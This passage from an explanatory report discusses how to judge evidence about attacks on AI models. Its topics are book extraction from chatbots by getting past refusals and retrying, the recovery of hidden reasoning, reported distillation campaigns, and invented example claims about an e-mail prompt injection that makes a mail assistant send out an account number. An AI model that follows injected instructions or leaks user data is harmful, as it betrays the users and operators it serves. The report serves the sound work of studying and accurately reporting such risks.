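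In the first step of the attack, the researchers tried to get the model to continue the opening of a book. If that worked, they repeatedly asked it to carry on. They had to bypass safeguards to complete the first step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. The table shows their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, scored by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that the model reproduced in long matching passages.

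| Model | Recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |

Most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books they expected the models to know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States.

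The four percentages aren't comparable. The researchers tuned reply length and other settings separately for each model. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of two settings on this book and kept the best, which was not always the best for other books. GPT-4.1 had produced about 3,200 words of the book when it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more by restarting at each chapter and retrying after refusals, so the 4.0% partly reflects where the refusals began and understates how much GPT-4.1 had memorised.

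Ahmed and colleagues therefore decline to rank the models, and say that a ranking would need a much larger study under more controlled conditions. The claim "Claude leaks 24 times as much as GPT-4.1" would be arithmetically correct, but based on one run of each model with different settings.

On 9 September 2025, the researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and gave them 90 days before publication. All but xAI acknowledged the message. An acknowledgement is much weaker than the confirmation Carlini and colleagues received, because a company can acknowledge a report without agreeing with it. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, they found that the procedure still worked on some of the systems. They published in 2026, and released full-length comparisons for only two books, both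 in the public domain.

These results are weak evidence about the several generations of models that developers have released since. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues published later book tests in March 2026, but their attack requires training the model further, which an ordinary chat user can't do. They withheld the extracted text, the training sets and the retrained models.

A live test from July 2026 involved newer systems and a different target, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and that providers hide from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes how outside researchers recovered such reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and reported this to the companies. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same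 attacks. Their paper is dated 10 August, so the attacks may have stopped working within about a month of the test. An undated claim that "these models leak their reasoning" would soon have become misleading.

### Campaigns that developers report

In all these tests the researchers play the attacker, so the results don't show who else would attack or what they would want. Reports from AI developers provide some evidence on both. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of copying Claude mainly wanted its abilities in coding, using tools and working through long tasks. One of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. An experiment can't show this kind of adaptation if the attacker's behavior and the target model are both fixed.

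OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an attempt, begun in July, to extract hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. According to Tom's Hardware, 16,000 requests came from over 4,000 users during two peak days, or about four each. The same article cites a September report in which Anthropic says Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 each. Any per-account limit low enough to stop either campaign would also stop many ordinary customers.

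Real copiers also tend to have less access to the model than some experiments assume. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains that a company copying its own model can use the model's internal activity or probabilities, while outsiders often have only covert or indirect access.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it identified the three companies from IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other firms, but its post does not include the logs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence linking part of the campaign OpenAI reported to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from such copying. OpenAI also gave no success rate and said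 the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep logs private, since publishing them could expose customers and help attackers avoid detection. But companies also have their own interests, and Anthropic, for example, uses its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported.

Even complete logs would cover only part of the attack, because the attacker trains the copy on its own computers. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans. The comparison is reasonable circumstantial evidence that MiniMax used the replies, but it doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's model. Similar outputs alone don't prove that one company trained on another's responses either, as IBTimes UK points out about more recent allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied GPT-6 Astra.

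Other sources provide some support. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, name six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and date the activity to at least late 2024. The agencies may have evidence that the developers lack, but they may also have relied partly on the developers' reports.

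Claims about defences are equally hard to check. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying its new safeguards have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at that rate, most alarms could be false if attacks are rare. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic counted and how common attacks are to judge what share of flagged customers are innocent.

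Together, these reports are good evidence that companies have tried to copy models on a large scale, but a claim that anyone has extracted an account number from a mail assistant would need a separate incident report.

### Three claims about the mail assistant

The following statements show how researchers might word a claim about the mail assistant at each of MITRE's three evidence levels. The product and all the figures are invented.

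If the researchers have only a simulation, the attack is "feasible":

> In a simulation of ExampleMail 4.2, run on 3–7 August 2026, an attacker who could only send e-mail to the user obtained a planted account number in 216 of 1,000 runs (21.6%, 95% interval 19% to 24%). Each run used one message and a different mailbox. The runs cost $500, or about $2.30 per success, excluding development. The simulation included the product's own filters, but no spam filter, security staff or user who might notice the attack.

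A live test with the operator's permission can support "demonstrated":

> On 14 September 2026, with the operator's permission, researchers sent one e-mail to each of 60 live ExampleMail 4.2 accounts they had opened themselves. They had no other access during the attack. In four of the 60 accounts (6.7%, 95% interval 2% to 16%), the assistant sent the researchers the planted account number. Sender addresses cost $30, or $7.50 per success, excluding development. The researchers did not test repeated messages, real users' mailboxes or the response of security staff.

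"Realized" requires an incident with a real attacker:

> According to the operator's logs, an unknown outsider e-mailed 2,300 users of ExampleMail 4.2 between 1 and 30 September 2026. The assistant sent account numbers from nine of these users' mailboxes (0.4%, 95% interval 0.2% to 0.7%) to the outsider. The operator found no sign of access other than e-mail. The attacker's costs are unknown. The operator has not checked for leaks in a disguised form, and nobody has tested whether the attack works on version 4.3.

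The success rate falls from one statement to the next because evidence at a higher level comes from closer to real use, where an attack may well work less often. The interval for the live test lies entirely below the one for the simulation, so something in the real product, perhaps a spam filter, probably stopped some of the messages. The third interval allows only for chance, not for leaks that the operator missed or the possibility that this attacker was less skilled than the researchers.

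The original claim was that the attacker in the threat model obtains the number in at least 1% of runs. The live test supports this for accounts like the ones the researchers opened. The incident is a good reason not to apply the researchers' 6.7% figure to ordinary users, but it doesn't refute the claim, since the outsider may have used a cruder message.

Combining the statements can produce a false claim even when each is true. For example, "Researchers confirmed on the live product an attack that works 21.6% of the time" combines the success rate from the first statement with the confirmation on the live product from the second.

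Suppose that only the simulation has taken place, and the researchers' press release reads:

> Hackers can steal your bank details through AI mail assistants, and the attack works one time in five.

No hacker has done this, the bank details were invented, and the researchers tested a copy of one product without several of its likely defences. An accurate version is only slightly longer:

> In a simulation of one AI mail assistant, a single e-mail made it send out an invented account number about one time in five. Nobody has yet tried the attack on the real product.
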